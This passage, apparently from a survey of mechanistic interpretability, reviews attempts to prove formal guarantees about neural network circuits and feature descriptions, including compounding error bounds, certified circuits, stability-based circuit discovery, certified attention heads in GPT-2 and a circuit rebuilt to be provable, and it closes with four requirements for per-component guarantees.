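The main obstacle to larger proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The table that determines how much attention each number gets is the product of several simpler matrices. One pattern in this table, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the finished table with this pattern causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix first and assumed that the parts they removed combine in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

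Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how a proof for a whole network could work, using a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. The error in that description obeys

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.001, the bound after 10 layers is about 1. After 30 layers it is about a million. The real errors may well cancel out, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason, only the fact that random-looking errors tend to cancel.

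Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof treats each neuron as though only its strongest feature mattered, and has to allow for the contributions of the others. That allowance is large in an ordinary crosscoder for a language model with 33 million parameters, where the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron.

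The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on these weaker contributions. The strongest feature's share rose to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. In one layer, with a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full description achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes components easier to check one at a time. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons, but for the full model they are still vacuous, allowing any level of performance.

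### Circuits with formal guarantees

Other researchers certify a single circuit rather than a whole model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits that match the full network, within a tolerance, on every input close to a few examples. They gave the circuit and the full network the same input and used a verification program to bound the largest possible difference between their outputs. Their search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the program can prove that the difference stays within the tolerance.

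For comparison, they also found circuits in the ordinary way, by checking the difference only on the examples themselves. That took less than a second, but most of the resulting circuits failed when the program checked all the nearby inputs:

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
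| Recognising handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, but each guarantee covers just three images and tiny changes to them. For handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the certified ones grew to include most of the network.

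The tolerance was also generous. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct answer could differ from the network's by 2, enough to change the odds of that answer about sevenfold. Even close agreement with the network would not be evidence that the network is right.

A second kind of guarantee covers the parts outside the circuit. The circuit must give nearly the same output when those parts take the values they would have on any other input in the neighbourhood. Finding a circuit that meets this requirement took up to 90 minutes.

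Hadad and colleagues also worked out when it is enough to remove components one at a time. A search that tries only single removals will keep both members of a pair that cancel each other out. They proved that this can't happen if the circuit has to work for every possible mixture of values in the components outside it. Such a circuit still works when a component is added, because the component's true value is one of those already covered. The proof assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input, an assumption that real networks can easily violate.

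### Guarantees about the explanation only

Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee that requires much less computation, but it concerns how researchers find a circuit, not what the circuit does. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different set can give a different circuit. Anani and colleagues delete examples at random, rerun the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if it appears consistently. With 99.9% confidence, they would still keep those components if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples.

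The method works on much larger models because it never analyses the network's arithmetic. It takes about 2.4 seconds per image class in ResNet-101, a standard classifier, and also works on GPT-2 small. For images, the guarantee covers one changed example out of 50. For one language task it covers 59 changes, but to get this the researchers deleted 99% of the examples in each run, leaving an average of one prompt out of 100.

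Anani and colleagues found that leaving out unstable components made circuits smaller and often more accurate. In a circuit for digital watches, many of the excluded neurons responded to hands and wrists. But the same rule discards the rarely used components that a tester may want to find. In the image experiments, each example had a 40% chance of being included in a run, so a component that mattered for only one photograph would appear in about 40% of the runs, far too few for the method to keep it.

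### Neighbourhoods with no real text in them

Language is harder to certify than images because words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so researchers allow small changes to the embeddings instead. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to re-examine two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated names. They asked whether each head would keep attending most to the same token if every number in the embeddings changed by up to 0.0005.

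The proof succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other, although both heads had the same label. The pair as a whole therefore also passed on only one sentence. However, the second head attended to the expected token in only 36 of the sentences, and a missing proof doesn't mean that the head's behaviour would change. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. That took about 45 minutes per sample.

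Each neighbourhood also contains only one sentence, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any other. The researchers estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can diverge from the model they describe. They chose neighbourhoods that contain real alternatives by including each word's synonyms. In one example, a small rewording changed the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In GPT-2, the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym overlapped by only 37% on average.

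Some of that change comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction also changed in 21% of such cases. To isolate the stand-in's error, Ladner and Althoff calculated upper limits on how much the stand-in could differ from the model for any activation in a region built from such rewordings. The limits grew in later layers. The largest errors that a direct search found also grew, so the increase is not due only to loose estimates.

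Training one layer's autoencoder with these limits in mind reduced them by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They also had to treat each layer separately, because verification programs can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

### Building a circuit to be provable

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead changed the model until a proof was possible. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. Somani started with a model about the size of GPT-2 small with simplified arithmetic, removed the layers that rescale activations, replaced the relevant attention with a short program, and adjusted only the parameters that read the program's output.

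The resulting circuit has three connections. A verification program took 67 seconds to confirm that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that irrelevant changes to a prompt make no difference, and that each connection matters for some prompt. It also confirmed that the choice stays the same under small changes to the final activations. Running the circuit on the whole list would be enough to show that it chooses the right marks, but there are infinitely many possible small changes to the activations, so that result needs a proof.

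This specification has a proof, but Somani says the proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, not to the original model. It also covers only the two quotation marks, so some other word could be more likely than either. At least one prompt outside the list makes the circuit fail. The approach did not transfer easily to a very similar task, choosing between square and curly closing brackets, where an exact circuit needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

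### The four requirements

A guarantee for every component requires the four things below. All four are available together only for toy problems, such as finding the largest of four numbers, where a tester could instead run the model on every input.

1. A complete inventory of components. This exists for parts that the designers defined, such as vocabulary entries, neurons and experts. It doesn't exist for the mechanisms that a language model learns. Adversarial parameter decomposition comes closest, but only for a small model.

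2. A specification for each component. Invented tasks and rebuilt circuits like Somani's have full ones, and vocabulary entries have partial ones. Nearly everything else in a language model has none.

3. A bound on interactions. Researchers have useful bounds for toy networks and for single layers of small language models. For a complete language model, the available bounds are vacuous.

4. A stated input domain. Every proof described here has one, but these domains are lists short enough to run through, random numbers, or small regions around a few examples. Nobody has written one that covers what people will type into a chatbot.
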